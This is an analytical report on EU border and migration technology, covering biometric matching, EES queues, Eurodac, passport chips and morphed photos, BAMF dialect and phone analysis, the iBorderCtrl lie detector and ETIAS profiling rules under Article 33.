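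The shared biometric matching service, live since June 2026, compares faces and fingerprints for several databases that used to have their own search engines. It holds templates, while the photographs and fingerprints are stored elsewhere. Officers with the right permissions can use it to search for a person across the EES, the VIS and Eurodac. The EU also plans a multiple-identity detector, which will use the service to find people who appear in different databases under different names. An officer will then have to decide whether each link results from fraud, a change of name after marriage or a false match.

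IDEMIA and Sopra Steria won the contract for the service in 2020 and planned it for more than 400 million people. At a false match rate of one in a million, searching that many records would produce about 400 false matches for every traveller. Keeping the chance of a false alert at 1% would require a rate of about one in 40 billion. Combining several fingerprints with a face makes such rates more realistic, since a stranger who resembles the traveller is unlikely to share four of their fingerprints too. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had achieved top results in NIST's one-to-many face test, but this helps travellers to Europe only if eu-LISA runs the version that NIST tested.

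So far the EES has had more trouble collecting biometrics than comparing them. When it started in October 2025, countries could begin with 10% of their border crossings and leave out biometrics for the first 60 days. The required share rose to 35% in January. Full operation formally began on 10 April 2026, but for 90 days, and then 60 more over the summer, border posts could still suspend parts of the system when queues grew too long.

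In June, Stefan Schulte, president of the airports' association ACI Europe, described hours-long queues and missed flights under the EU's new border system and warned of a "complete collapse" (Ingham, 2026, *Stop pretending the EU's new border system works, airports chief tells politicians*). A week later, airports and airlines jointly called the disruption "severe" and asked the EU for more flexibility (CP24, 2026, *Airports, airlines warn new EU border checks snarling summer travel*). *European airlines warn of new border rules breakdown during peak travel period* (Rose, 2026) described flights that were still half-full when the gate closed, and a shortage of border guards, suitable infrastructure and automated equipment.

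Comparing two templates takes a fraction of a second, but capturing a face or fingerprint takes much longer, so faster matching would barely shorten these queues. Suppose that registering a newcomer adds 90 seconds, and that a plane brings 180 newcomers to a hall with five open desks. The last of them will wait an extra 54 minutes, and another plane may have landed by then. If a guard accepts a poor fingerprint to keep the line moving, the system stores a poor template, and the traveller may fail verification on the next visit.

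Switching off the biometric checks clears the queue, but it also stops the search for people who have registered under another name. That search is much of the reason for collecting biometrics, because a stamp or passport scan is enough to record a date. A smuggler who knows which airports suspend the checks on August Saturdays can plan around them.

The emergency measures expired in September, and travel companies warned that the queues and missed flights could return, according to Euronews' *Travel industry piles pressure on EU* (2026). In October airlines and airports proposed six changes to the system. Liang's *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks* (2026) reports that they want simpler biometric checks and more registration before arrival. The Commission has defended the system's performance, according to the aviation news service CAPA, but the EU has made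 some concessions, with the informal extra time for nine member states and the December agreement on a travel app.

The app would meet part of the demand for earlier registration, and it could shorten the queues considerably if enough people used it. But travellers would submit some of their data where no guard can see who is holding the phone, so someone at the border would still need to check that the data belong to the traveller.

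### Eurodac and the six-year-olds

Eurodac, the asylum database, also relies on identification, and a match there can have much more serious consequences than a delay at an e-gate. When someone applies for asylum, officials search the database for earlier records of the same person. A hit may show that the applicant first entered through another member state, which may then have to handle the claim. After a false match, an applicant could face transfer to a country she has never visited, so fingerprint experts can check the results.

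The version of Eurodac launched in June 2026 covers more people and holds more data about them. Officials now record facial images, names and copies of identity documents as well as fingerprints. Eurodac also links all the records of one person, so the EU can now count applicants instead of applications. It still keeps asylum applicants' data for ten years, but it now keeps data on people caught crossing a border irregularly for five years, up from 18 months.

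The minimum age for taking biometrics has fallen from 14 to 6. EU legislators justified this partly as child protection, because a fingerprint may help to identify a missing child or reunite one with a parent. Specially trained officials must take the biometrics, and an adult relative or a representative must accompany the child. The Commission relied on research by its own Joint Research Centre, which found that automated fingerprint matching can work from the age of six if officials take enough care to get good images, though this is hard to do in a crowded reception centre on a Greek island.

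Facial images are a weaker fallback for children because their faces change so much. NIST tested this with 3.8 million searches of a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs. Grother reports that one algorithm from 2024 failed to match 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys first photographed in their early teens when it searched with a photograph taken ten years later. Some other algorithms did much better, and results were best for people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60. The children Eurodac now registers can be half the age of the youngest in that test, and their records may also last ten years.

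## What can software learn from documents, phones, speech and behaviour?

A match between Anna Novak's face and her passport photograph is weak evidence of her identity if the passport is forged. Software can also check the passport, and immigration authorities have tried using it to assess bank statements, names, accents, phones and facial movements. The results get less reliable in roughly that order, mainly because it becomes harder to find out whether the software was right. For example, authorities can ask a bank whether it issued a statement, but they have no register to check whether a nervous traveller was lying.

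### The passport and its chip

The two lines of characters at the bottom of Anna's photo page are the machine-readable zone. They repeat her name, nationality, date of birth, passport number and expiry date in a form that scanners can read, with check digits to reveal reading errors. If she was born on 14 March 1985, the zone shows 850314. The reader multiplies those digits by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1 and adds the results:

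(8 × 7) + (5 × 3) + (0 × 1) + (3 × 7) + (1 × 3) + (4 × 1) = 99

The last digit of the total, 9, is the check digit. If the scanner mistakes the 3 for an 8, the total becomes 134, and its last digit, 4, doesn't match the printed 9. A forger can also calculate the check digit, so check digits catch smudges and bad scans but do little against fraud.

The chip offers much better protection. It holds the same details and Anna's photograph. When Britain issued the passport, a computer calculated a hash of each file on the chip and signed the list of hashes with a secret key. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. At the border, the passport reader recalculates the hashes and checks the signature against a certificate that Britain has shared with other countries. If someone has replaced the photograph on the chip, its hash no longer matches the signed list. As long as the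 signature scheme is secure, nobody can sign a new list without Britain's key.

A valid signature proves that the issuing state signed the data on the chip and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the chip is the original, because a thief can copy the signature with the rest of the data. Many newer chips therefore hold a second secret key that a reader cannot extract, and they must use it to answer a random challenge. The signature also can't show who is carrying the passport, whether its owner has reported it stolen, or whether the applicant lied to the passport office. If the border authority lacks the issuing country's certificate, it can't check the signature.

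### Forged pages and blended portraits

Some travel documents have no chip, or a broken one. Document readers photograph the page under ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light, and software compares the inks, typefaces and security patterns with those of a genuine specimen. This works best on common documents in good condition. A worn passport or a newly designed one can look suspicious, and a skilled forgery may pass. If an applicant uploads a phone photograph of the page, the software has no infrared or ultraviolet image to examine.

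Portrait blending avoids these checks because the document is genuine. In 2014 Matteo Ferrara, Annalisa Franco and Davide Maltoni of the University of Bologna showed that software could match one blended portrait to both people whose faces went into it. If a passport office accepts such a picture, it will print a real passport and sign the blended image. Both people may then be able to use the passport at an e-gate, because a match threshold that allows for ten years of ageing can also accept a blend.

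Software can search for traces of blending, but it works less well on blending methods that are new to it and on printed and scanned pictures. A border system can also compare the passport portrait with a fresh photograph of the traveller, which provides more evidence. The simplest remedy is for passport offices to stop accepting pictures that applicants bring. Since May 2025 Germany has required digital photographs, either taken by the passport office or sent by a photographer through a secure channel. Passports issued before then can remain valid for up to ten years.

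### Bank statements, letters and interviews

Visa applicants often have to submit bank statements, payslips and employers' letters. Software can turn a scanned page into text, pick out the names, dates and amounts, and check whether they are consistent. For example, if a statement opens at £1,240 and lists £2,100 of deposits and £1,890 of withdrawals, it should close at £1,450, so a closing balance of £4,450 is wrong by £3,000. The software can also compare the layout with other statements from the same bank, or find that two unrelated applicants sent the same letter.

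These checks catch careless forgeries. A forger who corrects the sums will pass them, and most papers of this kind have no signature that a consulate can verify. An honest applicant may also fail because a small bank uses an unusual layout. Someone can settle the matter by contacting the bank or employer, so the software is much more useful for choosing which papers to check than for deciding that one is false.

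Language models can extract figures from long documents and also summarise them. The British Home Office piloted two such tools for asylum casework and published an evaluation in April 2025. One summarised interview transcripts and saved caseworkers about 23 minutes per case, and the other searched the office's country guidance and saved about 37 minutes per search. The Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. A summary can also omit a sentence that the claim depends on, such as one about a night in a police station. A caseworker can catch an invented detail by following the reference, but has to read the transcript to notice an omission, which uses up the time saved.

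### Names, dialects and phones in Germany

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) must often decide asylum claims without seeing a passport. About half of the asylum seekers in Germany in 2024 had no recognised identity papers, according to the MPs whose questions prompted the German government's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das erste Halbjahr 2025* (2025). The MPs add that a lack of papers is a poor guide to who needs protection, since 52.2% of applicants without papers received it when BAMF decided on the substance of their claims. BAMF has used several tools to test what such applicants say about their origin.

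The simplest tool converts names from Arabic script into Latin letters consistently, so that officials do not file one man under both "Mohammed" and "Muhammad". It also shows where a name is common. BAMF reported success rates of 85 to 90% for names from Syria and Iraq, but only about 35% for names from the Maghreb, where people often use French spellings.

Dialect recognition requires a longer chain of inference. An applicant describes a picture in her mother tongue over the telephone for about two minutes. Software compares the recording with its language models and calculates how likely each dialect is, and a report of the results goes into her file. BAMF used the software 15,052 times in 2021, according to the German government's August 2022 reply to parliament, *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. It had cost about €4 million by then.

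The government put the recognition rate for Arabic dialects at about 80% until 2020 and about 85% after BAMF retrained the models in 2021. Rates for the newly added languages were lower, at 73% for Dari and Persian and 78% for Pashto. The government declined to call the remainder an error rate, saying the result is only a hint about origin and proves nothing.

In 2021 the software's reports failed to support the applicant's account in about 22% of cases. If every recognition mistake conflicted with what the applicant had said, software with an 85% recognition rate would wrongly contradict 15 of every 100 honest applicants. On that assumption, the software's mistakes would have caused more than half of the contradictions.

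For Yemenis, the share of unsupported accounts rose from 8.7% in 2021 to 72.2% in the first half of 2022. Those percentages could come from groups as small as 23 and 18 people, but even then the jump is too large to be chance. Either many more people falsely claimed to be Yemeni, or retraining changed the results. The software had models for Levantine, Maghrebi, Iraqi, Egyptian and Gulf Arabic, but none for Yemeni or Sudanese Arabic. The share of unsupported Sudanese accounts reached 70.6%.

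Even perfect dialect recognition would not always show which country someone comes from, because dialects cross borders and people change how they speak when they move. A Syrian who grew up near the Iraqi border may sound Iraqi. BAMF says the interviewer must raise any contradiction with the applicant and can, in exceptional cases, order a separate report from a linguist. This is a sensible safeguard, but the applicant then has to explain away the software's result. An evaluation was due in 2018, but when someone asked for its results, BAMF (2022) replied that it was still planning one.

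Phone analysis uses traces of an applicant's actual contacts and movements. Officials connect the unlocked phone to a computer, which extracts the data and produces a report (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The report can list the country codes of calls and contacts, the languages of messages, and locations. This information may suggest a nationality but does not establish it. A phone bought in Turkey on the way to Germany may contain mostly data from Turkey, and a second-hand phone may hold traces of its previous owner.

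BAMF officials read nearly 7,000 devices between January and July 2018, according to a parliamentary paper from the Deutscher Bundestag. In those early years, about two-thirds of the reports yielded nothing usable, about a third supported the applicant's account, and around 2% contradicted it. The supporting reports may help applicants who have no other evidence, but BAMF also searched the phones of the two-thirds whose reports were unusable, and most phones contain messages from people who are not applicants themselves.

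The civil rights organisation GFF backed lawsuits against the practice. In one of them, *BVerwG 1 C 19.21* (2023), the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) ruled for an Afghan woman whose phone BAMF had read when she registered. She had brought an Afghan identity document and a marriage certificate. The court held that BAMF could not routinely read phones at registration without first considering milder ways to establish identity, as Palmiotto and Ozkul explain in *Like Handing My Whole Life Over*, but it did not forbid phone analysis altogether.

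The practice continues under a revised law. An internal instruction, BAMF's *Auslesen mobiler Datenträger* (2024), requires applicants without a valid passport or other suitable proof of identity to hand over their devices and access details on request. In June 2025 Jentsch Rechtsanwälte (2025), a law firm acting for a complainant, asked the federal data protection commissioner to ban phone analysis, arguing that the revised law still violated EU data protection rules. Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, had already concluded that dialect recognition, phone analysis and automated analysis of asylum applications cost a lot and produced little. BAMF now has to redevelop its IT system for the EU's asylum reform, according to the Bundesregierung's *IT-Umstellung in Verbindung mit der Umsetzung der GEAS-Reform* (2026). That would be a good time to carry out the missing evaluation.

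### iBorderCtrl

The EU spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a project that ran from 2016 to 2019 and tested border technologies in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. Its best-known component was an automated lie detector. Travellers registered at home and answered questions from an animated border guard while a webcam filmed them. The system combined the lie detector's result with other checks to produce a risk assessment for a human guard. The travellers in the pilot were volunteers.

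O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, explain how the detector scored a face. Software located the head and eyes in each frame of video and recorded small changes, such as an eye going from open to half-closed. It summarised these in 38 channels for each second. A neural network then gave each second a score, d, between −1 for truthful and +1 for deceptive. The score for an answer was the average over its n usable seconds:

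D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

An answer counted as truthful at −0.05 or below and as deceptive at +0.05 or above. Anything in between was "unknown".

To train and test the network, the team filmed 32 volunteers, who each packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions. Fifteen used their real identities and told the truth. The other 17 received false identities, and a helper hid a forbidden item in their luggage, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. The guard was not yet animated, and a researcher operated a static picture of it from behind the scenes.

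The network was about 96% accurate when it was tested on different seconds of video from the same people used in training. The developers recognised that this test was too easy, so they also held back one truthful and one deceptive volunteer, trained the network on the other 30, and tested it on those two. Over nine runs, average accuracy fell to 75.55% for truthful volunteers and 73.66% for deceptive ones. Results for individuals ranged from 10% to 100%.

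Nine runs are far too few to show that the system does better than guessing. A rough 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the deceptive volunteers is about 47% to 100%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The 86,586 seconds of data do not help much, because seconds recorded from the same person are not independent evidence. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2020) make this objection in *The politics of deceptive borders* and suspect that the network had memorised peculiarities of its few subjects.

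The groups also differed in their mix of men and women, with 7 of the 10 women playing deceivers, compared with 10 of the 22 men. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that the network received each person's sex as an input, so it could have improved its score by treating women as more likely to lie. The network's accuracy was lower for the only truthful woman in the nine runs, at 38%, than for any other truthful volunteer. One woman's result is weak evidence of bias, but a test for border use would have to rule that bias out.

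Even a larger and better balanced sample would not reproduce the conditions at a border. The deceivers were reciting a biography they had just learned and had nothing to lose. At a real border, a smuggler may know his story by heart and an honest traveller may be terrified of being sent home. The developers would need film of real travellers and a reliable record of which ones had lied, but border guards only know about the liars they catch. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik add that even at the reported accuracy, if 5% of travellers lied, only about 14% of the people the system flagged would be liars.

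A journalist's experience fits the developers' own numbers. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes a reporter who answered every question honestly at the Serbian-Hungarian border. The system judged 4 of her 16 answers false and gave her 48 out of 100. A Hungarian policeman said the score suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out, and she learned the result only by filing a data access request. If about 24% of honest answers look deceptive, an honest traveller would have about four of 16 answers judged false, on average. If the errors were independent, about 99% of honest travellers would have at least one answer judged false.

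Psychologists have found no single gesture that reveals a lie, and many reject the theory that fleeting expressions do. The developers, O'Shea and colleagues, answered the charge of pseudoscience by arguing that their network didn't depend on any such theory, because it learned combinations of many small movements from examples. Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, allow that a disputed theory may not matter if a system demonstrably works. The case for the system then depends entirely on the accuracy test. They also point out that the reported accuracy was no better than the 76.7% that trained parole officers achieved in one study.

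The team presented its test as early work on an untuned system and expected more data to improve it. Biometric Update's *EU to pilot AI facial analysis to catch dishonest travelers* reports that a project representative hoped for 85% and that guards would not use the pilot scores to refuse entry. In its FAQ, quoted in Techdirt's *EU Funded Automated Deception Detection Border Security Project Concludes* (2023), the project conceded that false positives were unavoidable but said the same of human decisions. Guards do misjudge people, but their mistakes vary from guard to guard, whereas a single faulty model would repeat its mistakes at every crossing.

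The consortium's closing report, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, calls the pilot results of individual modules promising and says the work validated the basic concept, but it gives no accuracy figures for the lie detector. Minkin and Brandner note that the project never disclosed its field test results, which would have been the most useful evidence.

### Patrick Breyer's lawsuit

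Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament for the German Pirate Party, asked the EU's research agency for documents on the iBorderCtrl project. The agency released only some of them in January 2019, and he sued. In December 2021, the EU's General Court partly annulled the agency's refusal. According to Biometric Update's *Partial success in transparency lawsuit into EU’s AI lie detector research*, the judgment gave access to general assessments of the ethics and legality of automated lie detection, but let the agency withhold assessments specific to iBorderCtrl, along with results, to protect commercial interests.

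Breyer appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023. De Bandt's *Breyer Case* explains that the Court still corrected some of the General Court's reasoning. The General Court had relied on project members' obligation to respect fundamental rights. The Court of Justice said that this obligation does not show that they complied, so it can't justify keeping the public from checking. Patrick Breyer's *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* also concludes from the ruling that a project's results are not automatically trade secrets.

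The project and the Commission had told critics that this was only research. *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021) describes a document, which Breyer managed to read despite its redactions, that undermines this defence. It said that using the results might require legal reforms and proposed approaching lawmakers and border authorities. It also warned that public controversy could "hamper the implementation" of the necessary policies. The EU then put about €8 million into another project, TRESSPASS, which combined risk profiling with observation of travellers' behaviour. Still, iBorderCtrl's lie detector never went into service.

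### AVATAR and the AI Act

The American counterpart is AVATAR, an interviewing kiosk developed at the University of Arizona, which researchers tested at the US-Mexico border and with European border guards in the early 2010s. It relied more on voice and eye movements. Some of its experiments were more realistic than the suitcase test because participants committed a mock crime and could earn a bonus by convincing a professional interviewer, though they were still following instructions. In 2018 one of its developers, Aaron Elkins, put its accuracy at 60 to 75%, and sometimes 80%. The trials did not lead to routine use at the American border.

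Yang and colleagues found no lie detectors or emotion detectors in use at EU borders in 2024. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not ban them there, although critics asked for a ban. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but classes polygraphs and similar tools for migration and border control as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The classification does not authorise the use of lie detectors, so a border authority would still need a legal basis in another law. The high-risk list also includes AI that helps officials examine asylum or visa applications, including the reliability of evidence, so it probably covers dialect recognition.

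## How will Europe turn a travel form into a risk flag?

ETIAS, the planned EU travel authorisation, will use the answers that Anna Novak types into a form, not lie detectors, fingerprints or photographs of her. The 2018 law that established it sets out each step and deadline, so her application can be followed through the system before it starts operating.

### The searches

Anna will have to give her passport details, address, parents' first names and any other nationality she holds, and choose her occupation from a fixed list of job groups. She will also have to say whether she has been ordered to leave an EU state or another visa-exempt country in the past ten years, and answer a question about terrorist offences covering the past 20 years. The system will record the IP address she applies from.

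After she pays, the central system will open a file and run the searches that *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) requires. It must check the Schengen Information System (SIS), the EES, the Visa Information System (VIS), Eurodac, Europol's data, earlier ETIAS applications and two Interpol databases of travel documents. Most of these searches look for something specific, such as a stolen passport, an entry ban, an arrest warrant or a refused visa. A 2021 amendment added alerts about people whom a member state has ordered to return home. If the applicant is a child, the system also checks whether a parent or guardian is wanted or banned.

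One search checks whether the EES has ever reported the applicant as an overstayer. If guards had failed to record Anna's exit from Amsterdam, the mistake would show up in this search, while she was still planning her next trip.

The hits have different legal consequences. If SIS lists the passport as stolen, or contains a ban on the applicant's entry, officials must refuse the authorisation. If only Interpol lists the passport as stolen, they must assess the case first. This caution is justified because governments can misuse such reports. Statewatch, a civil liberties group that monitors EU policing, describes in *‘Travel intelligence’* how Turkish authorities have reported people's passports as lost or stolen to stop them travelling. Turkish citizens need visas, so ETIAS will not cover them, but visa applications will go through the same Interpol search.

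The system then compares the form with the ETIAS watchlist. An entry may consist of a single item, such as a phone number, an email address or an IP address. If Anna applied over hotel wi-fi that a suspect had also used, she could get a hit even if they had nothing else in common. Before adding an entry, Europol or a member state must estimate how many extra applications it would send to manual review. This should keep the most common surnames off the list.

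The authorities may not put someone on the watchlist if SIS already has a matching alert, and they must use SIS whenever the case meets the conditions for an alert. Statewatch correctly infers from these rules that the watchlist is for people against whom the authorities have too little evidence to justify one. Europol and the member states must review their entries at least once a year, but an entry based on a weak suspicion can stay on the list if nobody finds evidence either way.

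Last come the screening rules, which compare Anna's traits with the risk indicators.

### What happens after a hit

If none of these checks produces a hit, the system issues the authorisation and emails Anna. If one does, the Central Unit at Frontex has 12 hours to check whether the data match. If they don't, its staff delete the false hit, and the system approves her automatically unless there is another hit.

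This check protects Anna well from being mistaken for someone with the same name who is wanted for arrest. It does little for her if she has triggered a screening rule, because staff confirm only that her traits match the indicator, not whether those traits make her a risk.

A confirmed hit goes to a National Unit, normally in the country that supplied the data behind the hit. Otherwise the case goes to the first country the applicant plans to visit, which for Anna is the Netherlands. If she answered yes to a question about convictions, conflict zones or orders to leave, and there is no other hit, her application goes directly to the National Unit.

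The National Unit has 96 hours from the application to decide, unless it needs more documents or an interview. If another member state supplied the data, that state's unit has 60 hours to give an opinion, and no reply counts as approval. If that state objects, the National Unit must normally refuse the application. Europol can also object, but the National Unit may overrule Europol if it records its reasons.

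The law is strictest about the screening rules. An official may never refuse someone automatically because a risk indicator matched, and must assess each applicant individually. Whether officials will do so depends on how they respond to a machine's suggestion.

An official who is unsure can approve the application with a flag that recommends a closer check at the border. Only border authorities can see the flag, so Anna could arrive with a valid authorisation and not know why a guard is taking her to another room.

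A refusal email must identify the National Unit and the legal ground, which might be only that the applicant "poses an illegal immigration risk". She can appeal in the country that refused her, under that country's law. The refusal also stays on file and produces a hit if she applies again, but the law forbids officials from automatically refusing her because of it.

### What Article 33 allows

Article 33 of the regulation governs the screening rules, which its chapter, *The ETIAS screening rules and the ETIAS watchlist*, describes as "an algorithm enabling profiling", but people write the profiles. The European Commission first defines what counts as a risk to security, a risk of illegal immigration or a high epidemic risk. It then specifies particular risks, and the Central Unit translates those into indicators that the software can compare with a form.

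The Commission must base its definition on several kinds of evidence:

- EES statistics that show abnormal rates of overstaying or refusal of entry for a group of travellers
- ETIAS statistics that show abnormal rates of refused authorisations for a group
- correlations between answers on the form and later overstays or refusals of entry
- evidence from member states about security threats, or about overstays and refusals in their own territory
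- information on disease outbreaks from member states, the EU's disease control agency and the World Health Organization

An indicator may combine age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and job group. A made-up example is men aged 20 to 29 who live in a certain city, left education after secondary school and work in construction. Indicators must be "targeted and proportionate" and can never be based on sex or age alone. Article 33 also bans indicators based on information that reveals a person's race, skin colour, ethnic or social origin, genetic features or disability. The same ban covers language, religious and philosophical beliefs, opinions of any kind, sexual orientation, property, birth, and membership of a trade union or national minority.

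Neither ban covers nationality. The article describes an indicator as a "combination of data including one or several" of the permitted traits, and lawyers could argue about whether nationality alone counts as a combination. The proportionality requirement makes such a crude indicator hard to defend, but the text does not expressly exclude it.

The Commission must review the specific risks at least every six months. The Central Unit must assess its indicators before using them, evaluate them afterwards, and revise or delete them where needed, but Article 33 sets no interval for this. An indicator could therefore stay in use after the evidence for it is out of date if the Commission renews the underlying risk without much scrutiny.

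Some applicants are exempt from part of the screening because of whom they married. If Anna's husband were Irish and she were travelling with him under EU free movement law, the illegal immigration indicators would not apply to her, even if her other answers were the same.

### A fourfold risk that is usually wrong

Suppose a million people apply and 1% of them would overstay. Officials notice a group of 20,000 applicants, defined by nationality, age and job, 4% of whom would overstay. They write an indicator for the group, and the software flags all its members.

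| | Flagged group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Would overstay | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
| Would leave on time | 19,200 | 970,800 | 990,000 |
| All applicants | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The group's risk is four times the average. But the base rate, the share of all applicants who would overstay, is only 1%, so the group's risk is still only 4%, and 96 of every 100 people flagged would have gone home on time. The indicator also misses 92% of overstayers, because the group makes up only 2% of applicants and, at four times the average risk, accounts for only 8% of overstayers.

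The indicator could still be useful. If an official needs ten minutes per file, finding each future overstayer takes about 4 hours of checking in this group, compared with about 17 hours among applicants chosen at random. But this helps only if the official can tell the 4 in 100 who will overstay from the 96 who won't. Asking for a job contract or a bank statement may help. If it doesn't, the official must either approve everyone in the group, which makes the flag pointless, or refuse honest people because others like them have overstayed.

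The 4% figure may be wrong. When guards switch off the EES to clear a queue, some departures go unrecorded. If the true overstay rate in a group is 1% and the system misses the exits of 3% of those who leave on time, the recorded rate will be about 4%. Tourists of a nationality that mostly flies home on crowded August Saturdays could therefore appear four times as likely to overstay as they really are.

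Narrow groups can also look risky by chance. With 59 nationalities, two sexes, four levels of education and, say, six age ranges and ten job groups, there are 28,320 possible combinations, even without counting cities. If each group had 50 travellers, all with the same 1% chance of overstaying, about 2,500 groups would contain at least two overstayers by luck alone, a rate of 4% or more. Officials can guard against this by requiring large groups and checking whether a pattern recurs in the next period's data, but Article 33 does not set a minimum group size.

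Using refusals as evidence is riskier still, because officials refuse more people in a group they examine more closely. Refused applicants also never travel, so nobody finds out whether they would have gone home on time. Suppose 1% of a flagged group would overstay, and officials refuse 500 of its members without being able to pick out the overstayers. About 495 of those refusals are mistakes, but all 500 count as evidence for keeping the indicator.

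The Central Unit could approve a random sample of flagged applicants who have no other hit and see how many overstay. Governments might find this hard to explain if one of those people later committed a serious crime. But when the flagged risk is overstaying, the experiment would do little harm, and it would provide better evidence than any number of refusals.

### When a city stands in for race

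The form does not ask about race, but some of its permitted questions ask about things closely related to it. The regulation created an ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board to advise on such problems. The Board's first guidance note, *The risk for discrimination in the context of the ETIAS screening rules*, addresses them and is listed in Frontex's public register.

According to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, the note gives nationality, country of residence and city of residence as examples of "prohibited" indicators because they may act as proxies for colour, race or ethnic origin. It uses the example of a person from Detroit, where about 80% of residents are African American. An indicator that named Detroit would flag mostly Black people, even if the software had no data on anyone's race.

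However, Article 33 expressly permits the use of both nationality and city of residence, and an advisory board cannot change the regulation. To be consistent with the law, the note's objection is most likely only to using these traits as proxies. The Detroit example fits that reading because it concerns a specific city with a particular population.

The same reading also makes the best sense of Article 33 itself, because its ban and its list of permitted traits can both have an effect only if officials test how each indicator affects particular groups. A ban on every piece of information from which someone might guess ethnic origin would often rule out nationality, and the list would then mean very little. If the ban covered only explicit data on race, it would have almost no effect, because the form doesn't collect such data.

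Testing will be difficult because the Central Unit cannot count how many of the people it flags are Black if it never asks their race. It could use census figures for each city, but the people who fly to Europe may differ considerably from their neighbours. Education and job group raise a similar difficulty with "social origin" and "property", which are also banned information, because a rule aimed at cleaners with only primary schooling will rarely flag rich people.

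Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board* lists the Board's five seats. Data protection authorities hold two, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) holds one, and the other two belong to Frontex's own Fundamental Rights Officer and a forum that advises Frontex on rights. The Board is independent in law, but Frontex provides its secretariat and meeting rooms. The Guidance Board makes recommendations to the ETIAS Screening Board, which consists of Frontex, Europol and the National Units. The Screening Board must consider these recommendations but may reject them.

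The Board has at least been examining the right questions. FRA presented a project on discrimination in the screening algorithm (eucrim, *First Report of ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board Available*). In June 2025 the members discussed how to assess risk indicators before use (FRA, *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets*), and in April 2026 FRA reported a further discussion that included evaluating the rules after they have been applied. *Protecting Applicants’ Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch* (Riehle, 2025) describes a later guidance note on the reasons and file access that refused applicants should get.

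Civil society groups want more than advice. Access Now's *Uses of AI in migration and border control* (2022), a set of proposed amendments to the AI Act, describes automated risk profiling in migration as a serious threat to the right to non-discrimination and criticizes the frequent secrecy of the parameters. Officials have a reason for secrecy, because applicants choose their own job group and level of education, and someone who knew that "student" led to a flag could pick another occupation. But this argument is much weaker for nationality, age and sex, which are printed in the passport, and it doesn't justify keeping the indicators from an independent auditor.

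### The case for screening early

When the Commission proposed ETIAS in 2016, it argued that authorities knew a lot about visa applicants but very little about visa-exempt visitors until they arrived. The *ETIAS Info Pack* (2023) from ETOA, the European tourism association, makes the same case from the traveller's side. Border authorities now assess security, health and immigration risks once someone is at the border, and ETIAS would let them do it before the trip starts. A traveller whom a guard would turn away anyway is clearly better off being refused at home than at the airport after a long flight.

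Frontex's *The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board* also promises fewer control procedures on arrival and a shorter crossing. That is harder to believe, because guards will still have to check the ordinary entry conditions and will have to query an extra authorisation as well. Any time saved has to come from guards asking fewer questions of travellers the system has already approved.

Supporters can also point out that guards already profile travellers, from experience or prejudice, without a written rule. An ETIAS indicator will be written down, so someone can count whom it flags and delete it if it performs badly. This advantage depends on the Central Unit doing the counting and letting outsiders see the results, and on National Units not adding their own hunches.

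EU visa policy already depends on nationality. Anna can visit Amsterdam without a visa because she is British, while an Indian optician of the same age needs one. Article 14 of the regulation forbids discrimination in the use of ETIAS data on grounds of race, ethnic origin and many others, but it does not mention nationality. So a critic who rejects every use of nationality is objecting to visa policy as a whole. The proxy objection is narrower and harder to answer, because the law does forbid discrimination by race.

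### Could machine learning choose the indicators?

The screening rules in Article 33 are fixed between revisions. The software compares a form with indicators that the Central Unit has registered, and it doesn't learn from the applications it processes. The law is much less specific about how officials may find the patterns behind those indicators. An analyst could train a model on EES and ETIAS data, notice that it associates a certain job group with overstaying, and propose an ordinary written indicator for the Screening Board to discuss.

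A model that gave every applicant a risk score would be much harder to reconcile with Article 33. It might use thousands of interactions between traits, and the boards could hardly examine each one. A model that changed its own criteria from week to week would also bypass the consultation the law requires before officials revise an indicator.

According to Statewatch, eu-LISA has announced that AI will be permitted in ETIAS, and has suggested in a report that AI tools alone could process a decision that identifies someone as a risk. If "decision" means a flag, using AI would change the method more than the principle, since flagging will be automatic anyway. If it means a refusal, leaving it to AI alone would conflict with the regulation, which requires a member of staff to assess the risk and record the reasons. Statewatch also quotes the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula as saying that "all options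 are open".

In its 2022 ruling on passenger name records, the EU Court of Justice objected to self-learning systems that can change risk criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Statewatch reads the ruling as excluding AI from the choice of criteria, but it is somewhat narrower than that, and a model that only makes suggestions to an analyst might be allowed. The court was also interpreting a different law from the one that governs ETIAS, though it relied partly on the right to an effective remedy, which applies to ETIAS as well.

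The launch date could also affect when safeguards apply. Statewatch notes that EU information systems in operation before 2 August 2027 will not have to comply with the AI Act until at least 31 December 2030. If ETIAS starts in the first half of 2027 and contains AI, it could run for more than three years before it has to comply.

### The same design for visa applicants

A 2021 revision of the law on the Visa Information System (VIS) extends this kind of profiling to people who need a visa. According to Statewatch's *‘Travel intelligence’*, both sets of permitted traits include age range, sex, nationality, residence and occupation. The VIS version leaves out education and adds the purpose of travel, the countries of destination and the country of first entry. An indicator could therefore single out, for example, young men from one city who say they are visiting relatives in Belgium.

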